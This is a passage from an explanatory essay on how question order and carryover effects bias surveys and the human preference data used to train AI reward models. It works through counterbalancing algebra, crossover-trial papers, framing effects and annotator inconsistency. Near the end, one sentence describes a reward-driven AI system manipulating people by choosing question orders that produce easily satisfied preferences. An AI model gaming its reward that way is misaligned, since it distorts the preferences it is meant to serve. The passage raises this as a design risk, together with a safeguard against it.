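| A, then B, come directly before C | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The ordinary square triples the weight of the effect of having B directly before C, because C directly follows B in three of its four orders. The balanced square corrects this but misses the effect of the sequence A, B, C, because none of its orders contains it. It also gives too much weight to the effect of having both A and D before C, which happens in half of its orders but only a third of all orders. Recruiting more people would not reduce any of these errors. A designer can estimate the average over all 24 orders without assuming simple effects by giving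 each person an order drawn at random from all 24.

Jiang and Ding reach a similar conclusion about crossover experiments, in which each person receives several treatments in turn. An experiment can identify more effects if it uses more treatment sequences or if the researchers assume more about carryover. When half of the participants receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A, the data give an unbiased estimate of the difference between the treatments in the first period. Jiang and Ding show that no such estimate exists for the second period without a further assumption, such as no carryover.

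In the journalists survey, the communist question came second only when it followed the American one, so the 36-point gap could in principle reflect its position, carryover, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by asking another group an unrelated question before the communist one. They can average over the two orders without doing this, but the cause of the gap matters when deciding whether the average is useful, especially if carryover is stronger in one direction than the other.

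Ham and colleagues propose a test for carryover when an experiment has randomized the earlier tasks. The analyst first measures how strongly the current choice seems to depend on the previous task, then leaves the answers unchanged, redraws the earlier tasks many times by the experiment's own random procedure, and repeats the measurement each time. If the relationship is stronger in the real data than in nearly all of the redrawn versions, carryover is the likely reason. Their measure covers only the previous task, so it could easily miss effects of longer histories. A nonsignificant result therefore gives little support for using a balanced Latin square in place of all the orders.

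### Why the uncertainty depends on the number of people

A reward learner usually pools many answers from each annotator, and those answers share the annotator's habits and one randomly assigned order. The usual standard error formula treats the answers as independent, so it makes the results look more precise than they are. *Clustering by person* corrects this by treating people, rather than answers, as the independent units.

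The correction changes the order of two steps in the calculation. Let e_ij be the difference between person i's answer to question j and the average answer. The usual formula squares every e_ij and then adds the squares. The clustered formula first adds up the differences for each person, and then squares that person's total:

estimated variance of the pooled rate = Σ_i (Σ_j e_ij)² / (number of answers)².

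The differences add up in a person's total if that person keeps choosing the first-listed response. If a person's answers are unrelated to each other, the differences mostly cancel, and the two formulas give similar results.

Suppose 200 annotators each make 20 comparisons and choose option a in half of them. The usual formula treats these as 4,000 independent answers and gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the margin is about 2.6 points. For a single question that each person answers once, clustering by person makes no practical difference.

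The right cluster is the unit that receives the random order. If a company draws one order for each team of annotators and everyone on the team follows it, the company should cluster by team. Ten teams of 100 people then provide only ten independent draws of the order.

Jiang and Ding recommend a clustered formula for estimating uncertainty in crossover experiments and show that it tends to overstate the uncertainty in large samples. An exact formula would need to include how much the treatment effect varies from person to person. For question order, that variation again depends on what the same person would have said under two different orders.

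## What does counterbalancing leave in when earlier questions change later answers?

Counterbalancing removes the effect of position from a comparison between two options. It removes carryover only if each option, when it comes first, shifts the rating of the other by the same amount and in the same direction. Otherwise, some carryover stays in the average.

### Two options in two orders

Suppose people rate two options, a and b, from 0 to 100. Half of them rate a first and half rate b first. Let A and B be the average ratings of a and b when each is rated first. Rating a first shifts the later rating of b by λ_a, and rating b first shifts the later rating of a by λ_b. Position alone may also matter, so let p be the amount by which any rating changes because it comes second.

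| | Average rating of a | Average rating of b |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate a first | A | B + p + λ_a |
| People who rate b first | A + p + λ_b | B |
| Both groups, weighted equally | A + (p + λ_b)/2 | B + (p + λ_a)/2 |

Subtracting the average for b from the average for a gives

counterbalanced difference = (A − B) + (λ_b − λ_a)/2.

The position effect cancels because it changes both averages by p/2. Carryover also cancels if λ_a = λ_b. Otherwise, half the difference between λ_a and λ_b remains.

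For example, suppose a gets 60 and b gets 50 in first position, with λ_a = −10, λ_b = +2 and no position effect. Then a averages (60 + 62)/2 = 61 and b averages (50 + 40)/2 = 45. The counterbalanced difference is 16 points, compared with 10 in first position.

Researchers often call carryover that cancels "symmetric", which can be misleading because effects of equal size don't cancel when they have opposite signs. For example, λ_a = −6 and λ_b = +6 add six points to the difference. Two familiar kinds of carryover have opposite signs. In a contrast effect, a good option makes the next one look worse and a poor option makes the next one look better, so the difference widens. In an assimilation effect, people move their second rating towards their first, so the difference narrows.

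The journalists survey looks like assimilation. In 1948, when each question was asked first, support was 90% for American reporters and 37% for communist reporters, a lead of 53 points. When each question was asked second, support was 24 points lower for American reporters and 36 points higher for communist reporters. The counterbalanced lead is therefore 53 + (−24 − 36)/2 = 23 points, less than half the first-position lead. In the 1980 survey, the same calculation reduces the lead from 26 points to 8.

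The order effect does not cancel when the quantity of interest is the answer to a single question. The pooled 55% who would admit communist reporters is 37% plus half of the 36-point shift. This matters for reward learners that use choices, because "do you prefer a or b?" is one question. If an earlier comparison pushes people towards a, subtraction can't remove the push because there is no second rating that shares it.

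First-position answers also count for less in a longer questionnaire. If n questions come in random order, each is first for only one person in n, so the average includes (n − 1)/n of the typical carryover, compared with half for two questions. If a always gains two points and b always loses ten when they aren't first, the difference between them is 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 points with two questions and 10 + 0.95 × 12 = 21.4 points with 20.

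### When the average equals the first-position difference

Medical researchers face the same problem in crossover trials, which three recent papers analyse using potential outcomes. Their results apply here if we treat rating a and rating b as the two treatments and the rating given as the outcome.

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, aim to estimate the average treatment effect, which an ordinary experiment would find by giving each person only one treatment. Here that is A − B. They measure carryover against an answer that nobody ever gives in such a design: the rating a person would give at the second point in time without having rated anything before. Besides the usual assumption that people don't affect each other, they list three conditions under which the counterbalanced average equals the average treatment effect:

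- Carryover is the same on average in both directions.
- The passage of time alone changes the ratings of both options by the same amount.
- After adjustment for measured characteristics, the people who rate a second are comparable with those who rate b second.

The last condition can fail even though the order was random, because the first question may have changed the annotators. If a disturbing response makes some of them upset or inattentive, the two groups differ by the time they reach the second question.

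Ho and Min illustrate this with simulated data from 1,000 people and a true effect of 1. The first treatment changed a personal characteristic, which then affected the second outcome. By the formula above, if the treatment raises the second outcome by four points through that characteristic, the pooled estimate falls from +1 to −1. Adjusting for the characteristic removed the bias, but only because they had built the simulation and knew which characteristic to measure.

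Jiang and Ding define separate effects for each period and each history of earlier treatments. They show that adding two groups to a two-period experiment, one that receives a twice and one that receives b twice, makes all these effects identifiable. The carryover effect on b, for instance, is the difference between the average rating of b after a and its average after b. But in a questionnaire, this would mean asking some people the same question twice, and they may simply repeat their first answer.

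When some sequences are missing, Jiang and Ding use a regression with one coefficient for the average outcome in each period under each sequence. The analyst writes assumptions such as "no carryover" as restrictions on these coefficients and checks whether the data and restrictions together determine all of them. If they do, restricted least squares estimates them, and a further test checks whether the data conflict with the assumptions.

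Jiang and Ding applied the method to a trial of a painkiller for menstrual pain, in which each patient received the active drug in two periods and a placebo in one. The three sequences could not identify the effects if carryover was possible, so they assumed there was none. Under that assumption, the drug raised the share of patients reporting relief by 55, 51 and 58 percentage points in the three periods. Assuming a constant effect gave an estimate of 55 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 42 to 67.

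The test of the no-carryover assumption gave p = 0.056, which is only weak reassurance, especially since the test is designed to err on the side of not rejecting the assumption. A conventional mixed-effects model estimated the drug's effect at 28 points, with an interval from 16 to 40. Both this model and Jiang and Ding's method show a benefit, but their intervals don't overlap, although Jiang and Ding call the results broadly consistent.

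Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive a more general form of the formula in the two-option example. Pooling estimates τ + δ/2, where τ is the average treatment effect and δ is the gap between the two average carryover effects (λ_b − λ_a in the notation used here). Pooling therefore estimates τ if average carryover is the same under both orders, even if carryover differs from person to person and its average isn't zero.

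Liu and Zhang also show how to handle groups of unequal size. Suppose two-thirds of people rate a first, and the average first-position ratings are 60 for a and 50 for b. There is no carryover, but every second rating is six points lower. The plain averages are then 58 for a and 46 for b, a difference of 12. Liu and Zhang calculate the difference at each position and average the two, which gives the correct 10. An analyst can do this with a regression that includes position and its interaction with the option, and clusters standard errors by person.

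### Why a test for carryover offers little protection

Liu and Zhang reanalysed an experiment by Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston on support for government spending. The 453 respondents rated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, on a three-point scale. In the first answers alone, support was 0.289 points lower for "welfare" (standard error 0.070). With both answers included, the difference was 0.278 points (standard error 0.033). The estimated carryover gap was 0.021 points.

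The carryover test compares the sum of each person's two ratings between the groups. In the two-option example, this sum averages A + B + p + λ_a when a comes first and A + B + p + λ_b when b comes first, so the difference estimates the carryover gap. But the sums also vary because some people rate everything higher than others do, which makes the test imprecise. This variation largely cancels out in the pooled estimate, which uses the difference between each person's two ratings.

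In the welfare experiment, a carryover gap had to be 0.34 points, larger than the wording effect, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To demonstrate the problem, Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. This reduced the pooled wording effect from 0.28 to about 0.18 points, but the test still found no significant carryover.

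Some researchers pool all the answers if the test is not significant and otherwise use only the first answers. Liu and Zhang calculate that a nominal 95% confidence interval from this two-step procedure would contain the true effect 92.4% of the time if there were no carryover gap. With a gap of 0.19 points, this would fall to 43.3%.

They recommend asking how large a gap would overturn the result. Correcting for a gap δ means subtracting δ/2 from the pooled estimate. If t is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error, the result stops being significant at the 5% level when the gap reaches

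2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) × pooled estimate.

In the welfare experiment, the absolute value of t is about 8.5, so the gap would have to be 1.54 times the estimated effect, or about 0.43 points. Across eight papers with significant pooled results, the gap needed averaged 1.17 times the effect, while the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the effect. Liu and Zhang conclude that the direction of published effects is generally robust to plausible carryover.

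This doesn't mean that carryover is small whenever researchers ask related questions. In the 1948 journalists survey, the gap was 60 points and the pooled lead only 23, a ratio of 2.6. The carryover worked against American reporters, so they would still lead in first position, but the pooled figure greatly understates that lead. Five of the eight papers also had an average gap that worked against the effect, which is what assimilation would produce. Liu and Zhang started with 33 papers, but could calculate the gap for only eight. Six of these had significant pooled results, and Liu and Zhang added two other papers. Of the 25 they could not use, 14 had given everyone the same first condition. The most common problem with the other 11 was a lack of usable data, such as a record of the order.

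### Avoiding carryover and what it costs

Using only first-position answers removes carryover without any assumption about its size, but it discards most of the data. In the welfare experiment, matching the precision of the pooled estimate would take more than four times as many people. In a ten-question survey, each person gives only one first-position answer, so collecting 400 such answers to every question takes 4,000 people instead of 400. A preference dataset with 100,000 comparisons would need 100,000 annotators.

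With a small sample, the pooled estimate may come closer to the first-position difference despite its bias. Given the standard errors from the welfare experiment, pooling has the smaller average squared error when the carryover gap is below about 0.12 points. This advantage disappears as the sample grows, because random error shrinks while the bias remains.

Researchers can also put unrelated questions between related ones. This may weaken carryover, but the added questions take time and can themselves affect later answers. Putting five in each gap of a 20-question survey would add 95 questions.

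Spacing the questions over several sessions gives people time to forget earlier ones. Ho and Min point out that a break may not help if the first treatment has changed something that persists, such as a habit. Someone who has learned a new way to judge responses may still use it in the next session. Longer breaks also cause more people to drop out.

Researchers can instead randomize each question independently of the one before. In the two-option example, a quarter of people would then see each of the sequences aa, ab, ba and bb. Ho and Min call this design sequential randomization and recommend it over ordinary counterbalancing. How well it works depends on the kind of carryover, as the earlier example with ratings of 60 and 50 shows.

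| Carryover in the example | Difference with ab and ba only | Difference with all four sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a first lowers any second rating by 10, and rating b first raises it by 2 | 16 | 10 |
| The same shifts, but only when the second option differs from the first | 16 | 13 |

Independent randomization removes the bias in the first case because the second ratings of a and b follow the same mix of earlier questions. It removes only half of the bias in the second case, where people who see an option again repeat their earlier rating. An annotation system can avoid most repetition by drawing each item from a large pool. But if an item affects some later items more than others, the averages will still differ from first-position ratings.

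### Choosing rules for hospital beds

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these methods to study how to allocate critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. It tested whether questions chosen carefully by an algorithm reveal people's preferences better than random questions do. Participants compared pairs of allocation policies, each described by the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

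Each person answered ten comparisons chosen by the algorithm and ten chosen at random. One group answered the algorithm's comparisons first, and the other answered the random ones first. Between the two blocks, everyone solved three short puzzles, which the researchers call "memory-cleansing" questions, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Finally, everyone chose between the policies recommended on the basis of each block.

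After exclusions, 193 people remained. Of the 155 who preferred one policy in the final question, 33 more chose the algorithm's recommendation than the one based on random questions. The results did not differ significantly between the 94 people who answered the algorithm's questions first and the 99 who answered the random questions first (p = 0.43). But with groups of this size, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 20 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate order effect.

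The study also can't show whether the puzzles reduced carryover, because every participant solved them. The average participant finished the whole questionnaire in 6.5 minutes, so the break was short. The puzzles have tempting wrong answers and might have made people more careful in the second block.

Reversing the blocks didn't vary the order within them. The algorithm used each answer to choose its next question, so carryover from one question to the next could change which policies people saw later. Researchers can't shuffle such a sequence afterwards without changing how the algorithm works. The final question always came after 20 other comparisons, so the study doesn't show how people would have chosen between the two recommended policies if asked that first.

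### The first-position answer as a different target

Johnston and colleagues judged both methods by people's last answers, whereas Ho and Min, and Liu and Zhang, use an effect free of carryover as their standard. The second standard often makes sense in medicine, because a doctor deciding which of two drugs to prescribe usually wants to know how each works in a patient who has not just taken the other.

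It is less clear why someone's opinion before considering a related question should count as the standard. If a sense of fairness explains the higher support for communist reporters when the question about them comes second, one analyst might call the increase a distortion and another might call it the result of better-considered answers, though both would calculate the carryover the same way.

The questionnaire influences first-position answers too. Johnston and colleagues noticed that people took longer over the first comparison while they got used to the format. In Eisenberg and Barry's experiment, assessors avoided extreme relevance ratings at the start. Any such effect of being first is part of A and B, so using only first-position answers doesn't remove it.

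First-position and order-averaged preferences are different quantities, so collecting more data won't make their estimates agree. In the example with ratings of 60 and 50, the estimate from first-position answers converges to 10 and the counterbalanced estimate converges to 16. Liu and Zhang show that whenever there is a carryover gap, the chance that the pooled confidence interval contains the first-position difference falls to zero as the sample grows, while its chance of containing the order-averaged difference stays at about 95%. Neither estimate is wrong in itself, but a researcher who reports 16 as a more precise estimate of the first-position difference is off by six points.

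## When does the order-averaged answer deserve to be called a preference?

The order-averaged answer is a good guide to what most people want if question order is irrelevant to their preferences, and if the people whose answers depend on order are either evenly divided or lean the same way as everyone else. The second condition is hard to check because each person answers under only one order. Economists have worked out what can be learned about preferences in this situation and which assumptions are required.

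### Four assumptions that link answers to preferences

Goldin and Reck study choices between two options that depend on a *frame*, which is a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but not what they want. Their examples include which option is the default and which one appears first. Question order is not on their list, but their results apply to it under four assumptions:

1. Question order doesn't change what people want.
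2. The order each person gets is unrelated to how they would answer, as it is when researchers assign it at random.
3. Order-consistent people, who would give the same answer under every order, choose what they prefer.
4. The order effect is monotone, so it moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

The first assumption separates framing effects from real changes in preference. Someone who chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer wants different things at different times. Something similar could have happened in the journalists survey. After hearing about American reporters in Russia, a respondent might have taken the second question to be about a deal in which both countries admit each other's reporters. Someone can support that deal and still oppose admitting communist reporters with nothing in return. For such a person, the question about communist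 reporters is about a different policy in each order, so there is no single preference to recover.

The third assumption fails if a bias affects people equally under every order. An annotator who always picks the longer response is order-consistent, but might choose differently after reading both responses carefully. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method removes only the effect of the frame.

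One answer per person can't confirm the fourth assumption, but a subgroup that moves the opposite way from everyone else would contradict it.

### The order-consistent people in the journalists survey

If the effect in the 1948 survey was monotone, nobody who said yes to communist reporters when that question came first would have said no when it came second. The 37% who said yes in first position are therefore all order-consistent supporters. By the same reasoning, the 27% who said no when the question came second would also have said no when it came first. Random assignment makes both groups representative, so

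order-consistent share = 0.37 + 0.27 = 0.64

share of these who favour admission = 0.37 / 0.64 = 0.58.

About 64% of Americans were order-consistent, and 58% of that group favoured admitting communist reporters. (Using the 36% that retellings often print, the figures are 63% and 57%.) The calculation gives only the size of the group and how it divided, so we can't tell from it which respondents were order-consistent.

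The question order swayed the other 36%, and their answers don't reveal what they wanted. Total support was 37% if all of them really opposed admission and 73% if all of them really favoured it. Under the four assumptions, the survey can't narrow this range.

Without the fourth assumption, some people may have moved the other way, saying yes when the communist question came first and no when it came second. The formula wrongly counts these people as order-consistent, half of them as supporters and half as opponents. This pulls the estimate towards 50%, so the true share of order-consistent people in favour must be at least 58%.

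The survey suggests a limit on how many people moved the other way. The most obvious reason to do so is that they had just refused to support American reporters and felt bound to refuse communist ones too. Only 10% refused American reporters when that question came first, so at most 10% could have reacted like this. The table shows how much this limit helps.

| Assumption about people who moved the other way | Order-consistent people | Share of these in favour | Share of the whole population in favour |
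|---|---|---|---|
| There were none | 64% | 58% | 37% to 73% |
| At most 10% of the population | 44% to 64% | 58% to 61% | 27% to 83% |
| Any number | 10% to 64% | 58% to 100% | 10% to 100% |

Goldin and Reck point out that without the monotone assumption, a majority may choose one option under each order even though most people prefer the other option. If 60% choose a under one order and 65% under the other, the share who prefer a could be as low as 60 − 35 = 25%.

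### How the average counts people swayed by the order

The equal-weight average for communist reporters is 55%. When the effect is monotone, this average has a simple interpretation. Every order-consistent person counts as one vote for the option they prefer, and every swayed person counts as half a vote for each option:

0.37 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The average therefore equals the true level of support if the people swayed by question order are evenly divided. Otherwise, the size of the error depends on how being swayed relates to what people want.

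In the simplest case, swayed people have the same mix of preferences as everyone else, and true support for admission is 58%. The average still gives the correct majority but understates its lead, because the half votes pull the result towards 50%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the average puts the reward for admission 0.20 above the reward for refusal, compared with 0.32 if it were fitted only to order-consistent people's answers.

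Understating a lead can change a decision that requires more than a simple majority. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum in which support depends on the wording of the question. If officials randomize the wording, a measure that needs a supermajority may fail because of voters whom the wording sways. For instance, if support is 55% under one wording and 75% under the other, the average is 65%, short of two-thirds. Among voters who would choose the same way under both wordings, support is 55/80, or about 69%.

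Averaging over orders can also distort comparisons between questions. Suppose 90% of people are order-consistent on one question and 60% of those favour the proposal, while on another question 40% are order-consistent and 70% of those favour the proposal. If people swayed by the order have the same preferences as the rest, the second proposal is more popular, with 70% support against 60%. But the averages are 59% for the first and 58% for the second. A reward learner that compares averages would rank the proposals wrongly because people are more easily swayed on the second question.

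The order-averaged majority can be wrong if the people swayed by question order want something different from everyone else. Suppose 40% of a population gives the same answer in either order, and 60% of that group prefers a. The order sways the other 60% of the population, and 80% of them prefer b, so 64% of the whole population prefers b.

| | Share of population | Prefer a | Votes for a in the average |
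|---|---|---|---|
| Order-consistent people | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Swayed people | 60% | 12% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 36% | 54% |

The average favours a, although nearly two-thirds of the population prefer b. The order-consistent people are no better a guide, since 60% of them prefer a. In the journalists survey, the majority for admission would be wrong if fewer than about 36% of the swayed people really favoured it.

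How likely this is depends on why some people are easily swayed. They may have weak preferences, so a small push changes their answer. Suppose the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve, and the order sways everyone within a certain distance of indifference. The curve that fits the journalists survey gives 56% in favour of admission, almost the same as the average. People close to indifference are split nearly evenly in this model, so counting each of them as half a vote each way introduces little error.

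This result depends on the symmetry of the bell curve. If a proposal has a few passionate supporters and many mild opponents, question order will mostly sway the opponents. Counting each swayed opponent as half a vote for and half a vote against can then show majority support for a proposal that most people oppose.

### Finding out what swayed people want

Goldin and Reck illustrate their methods with pension enrolment at a large American firm, where the frame is the default rather than the order. Before April 1998, new employees joined the plan only if they signed up, and 49.1% did. The firm then began enrolling new employees unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. The firm did not assign the default at random, but employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics.

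If the default's effect was monotone, 63.2% of employees were unaffected by it, and 77.7% of those employees preferred to enrol. The estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about the preferences of the other 36.8%.

| Assumption about employees swayed by the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as other employees | 77.7% |
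| They have the same preferences as other employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They accept the default because little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

The equal-weight average of the two enrolment rates is 67.5%. It gives the same majority as all three point estimates, but it is lower than any of them.

The evidence suggests that employees swayed by the default differ from the rest. With other characteristics held constant, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be unaffected by the default than those earning under $20,000. Among unaffected employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. An analyst who assumed that swayed employees had the same preferences as the rest would overestimate how many employees wanted the pension.

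Goldin and Reck also compared their estimates with whether employees stayed at the firm. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to enrol. In groups with a high estimated preference for enrolment, more employees were still at the firm after two years. This suggests that the estimates reflect what employees wanted. Developers could look for similar evidence about AI responses, such as whether people act on the advice they say they prefer.

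A second method is to change how easily people are swayed without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest time pressure or having some people memorise a ten-digit number. In a survey, researchers could put unrelated questions between the two related ones for a random half of respondents. An invented result for the journalists survey shows the logic:

| | Communist question first | Communist question second | Order-consistent people | Order-consistent supporters |
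|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions next to each other | 37% | 73% | 64% | 37% |
| Unrelated questions in between | 41% | 57% | 84% | 41% |

The extra questions make another 20% of the population order-consistent, but add only 4 percentage points to the order-consistent supporters. So 4/20, or 20%, of the people who stopped being swayed favour admission. If those still swayed have similar views, total support is 37% + 0.2 × 36%, or about 44%. The 55% average for adjacent questions would then have given the wrong majority.

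This method requires that the unrelated questions don't change what people want, which the data can't establish. It also requires a way to reduce the order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no detectable effect from instructions to reflect carefully, which would have been an obvious choice for moral dilemmas.

The calculations become harder with more than two orders. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Online Appendix*, show that an analyst can use the two most extreme frames if the frames push people in known directions. In a survey with questions A, B, C and D, for example, answering A or B before C might push people towards yes on C, and answering D before C might push them towards no. If nothing else about the order matters, the extreme frames are the orders ABCD and BACD on the yes side and DCAB and DCBA on the no side. Each side has two of the 24 possible orders, so randomizing 1,200 people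 across all 24 puts about 100 people on each side.

Suppose a survey has ten questions, and five of them push people toward one answer to the target question while four push them toward the other. Only about one person in 1,260 gets an order with all of the first five and none of the other four before the target, so the order-consistent share is hard to estimate. People swayed by the order also no longer count as exactly half a vote each. Someone who chooses a under 90% of the orders adds 0.9 of a vote to a, even if they prefer b.

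### Order as noise or as learning

So far, we have assumed that people swayed by order have a preference that the order hides. Treating order as noise relies on this assumption, which suggests that averaging over orders should work like averaging repeated measurements. This makes sense for option order when each layout favours the response on the left by the same amount, because the two biases cancel out.

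Question order often lacks this symmetry. In the journalists survey, nothing offset the push from the American question, so half of it stays in the average. A researcher could add a question that pushes people the other way, perhaps one about spying, but would need to check that the two pushes were equally strong. That would mean comparing the results with first-position answers, and someone who trusts those answers as the true preference could use them directly.

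Another view is that people learn as they answer, so later answers are better. Researchers who study how people value public goods distinguish *institutional learning*, which is getting used to the task, from *preference learning*, which is working out what one wants. Meyerhoff and Glenk (2015), in *Learning how to choose*, explain that both should make early answers more random than later ones. In *The first time is the hardest* (2012), people's choices were less random in the last eight questions than in the first eight, mainly because the first two answers were so erratic. The study attributes this largely to institutional learning, with only limited evidence of preference learning.

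On this view, a designer should discard the first few answers or use practice questions, because averaging all positions equally would mix good answers with clumsy early ones. But Meyerhoff and Glenk warn that a practice question can itself bias later choices by giving people a starting point for judging the options.

Institutional learning can't explain the journalists survey. Random answers pull a result towards 50%, so they could turn 73% support into 60%, but not into 37%. Support for American reporters was also closer to 50% when that question came second, but under institutional learning, later answers should be less random and therefore further from 50%.

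Preference learning is more plausible. When they heard the second question, respondents may have realised that they wanted to treat both sides equally. But people who had supported American reporters became more willing to admit communist ones, while people who had refused communist reporters became less willing to support American ones. If both groups had learned what they really wanted, their final views should have been similar. One way to test this would be to let respondents hear both questions before answering either.

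In a large experiment on improvements to tap water, Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012, *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*) told some participants about the choices in advance. This significantly changed how order affected people's preferences but did not eliminate the effects, so knowing the choices in advance does not always make people's answers independent of order.

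The average of two orders may also differ from what people say when they see both questions together. In the 2022 tweet-labelling study by Beck and colleagues, averaging the two orders gives about 43% for hate speech and 35% for offensive language, compared with 41% and 40% when both questions appeared on one screen. So averaging over orders is not a reliable substitute for asking the questions together.

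### Preferences that people construct while answering

Both views assume that people have a preference or are on their way to finding one. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering, so different ways of asking produce different preferences.

The best-known evidence comes from choices between bets. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets:

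- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the second, as did 87% of those who had chosen the first. Slovic explains that people setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. When choosing, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

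Economists tried to eliminate these reversals with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but the reversals persisted. In a later study by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, 40% to 50% of responses showed a reversal, and most of these occurred because people priced the riskier bet too high relative to their own choices. Slovic adds that the term "overpricing" doesn't imply that the choice is the true preference and the price a mistake.

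An earlier question, like the request for a price, could draw attention to one consideration. The question about American reporters may bring fairness to mind, while the communist question on its own may bring national security to mind. If people construct their answer from whichever consideration is more prominent, they have no existing preference for the average to recover. The average would then depend on how often the researcher uses each order, just as an average of someone's choices and prices would depend on how many of each the researcher collects.

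Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But it is unclear whether the markets revealed preferences people already had or taught them to adopt consistent ones. Annotators also rarely get such feedback, since nobody can tell them which of two responses they really prefer.

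Another reply is that only some people construct their answers. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks people swayed by question order have no preference worth counting can use only the order-consistent group's answers. For the journalists survey, this would mean reporting 58% and leaving out 36% of the population. The equal-weight average counts each of these people as half a vote for each side. Choosing between the two figures requires judging whether people without a firm view should influence the result.

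### Unstable answers in AI preference data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same problem affects the data used to train AI systems. They want developers to check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Some answers express a real preference, some are constructed on the spot, and some result from misunderstanding the task. Some are what survey researchers call *non-attitudes*, given by people with no opinion on the question.

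Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets in which people rated items on a scale up to 100. In PRISM, people rated responses from AI systems, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful a request to an AI system was. The researchers looked for cases in which one annotator had rated two very similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
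| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Inconsistent pairs for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator gave different ratings to the same prompt and response. One person rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as problems with the task and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification also depended heavily on the content, since they assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting.

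Their results on harm matter more for averaging because they show the kind of link between consistency and opinion that can make an average indicate the wrong majority. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. Adjusting for people's backgrounds would probably not solve the problem, because demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency.

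Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the link. The changed verdicts also don't show that the remaining annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

They include order consistency among the checks developers should make, but their experiments tested only repeated items and changes in wording. Repeated items probably came after different material each time, so some of the inconsistency in PRISM could be due to carryover effects. The analysis doesn't separate carryover effects from changes of mind or carelessness.

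Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable answer can reflect a preference. If an annotator chooses response a in 75% of contexts, they consider this a weak preference that developers can reasonably use for training. They make an exception for variation caused by features that a reward model should not learn, and they name presentation order as one.

Two annotators can both choose a 75% of the time for different reasons. The first weighs accuracy against tone each time and chooses a three times out of four, whatever the order. The second always chooses a under three of the four orders in use and always chooses b under the fourth. Changing how often each order occurs would leave the first annotator's 75% unchanged, but could move the second's to anything from 0% to 100%. A developer who records the order can tell the two apart by comparing each annotator's choices across orders, if each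 annotator judges enough similar pairs.

### When nothing settles what a person wants

Some AI alignment researchers go further and argue that the values of people swayed by question order are *underdetermined*. Someone may care about both press freedom and national security without having decided which matters more when they conflict. In that case, no fact about the person determines whether they "really" want to admit communist reporters, so neither order gives a wrong answer.

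The claim that values are underdetermined differs from the claim that people construct their preferences. A person could work out a view from scratch each time and still reach the same conclusion under every order. Underdetermined values allow more than one conclusion, even after careful thought. Someone who thinks values can be underdetermined can still accept that many people have firm opinions, including the order-consistent 64% in the journalists survey.

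Some people may be able to resolve such conflicts by thinking about them. A researcher could show respondents both questions, explain that order affects the answers, and ask what they want on reflection. But the explanation could also influence them. Researchers would have to decide what to include in it, and different versions might lead the same person to different conclusions.

If a person's values are underdetermined, averaging makes a decision that the person has not made. It may be a sensible compromise, but it needs a justification other than accuracy. A system that is rewarded for satisfying people's preferences and can choose the question order could also manipulate them, by learning to ask questions in whichever order produces preferences that are easy to satisfy. Fixing the order distribution in advance prevents this form of manipulation.

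### Conditions for using the average

Different explanations can be true of different people in the same survey. The explanations have different conditions for calling the average a preference, and they suggest different figures for the journalists survey when those conditions aren't met.

| Explanation of the order effect | When the average can count as a preference | What to report for communist reporters otherwise |
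|---|---|---|
| Order hides a stable preference | The effects of different orders cancel out, or swayed people are evenly divided. If only the majority matters, it is enough that swayed people lean the same way as the rest. | 37% to 73%, if the effect is monotone |
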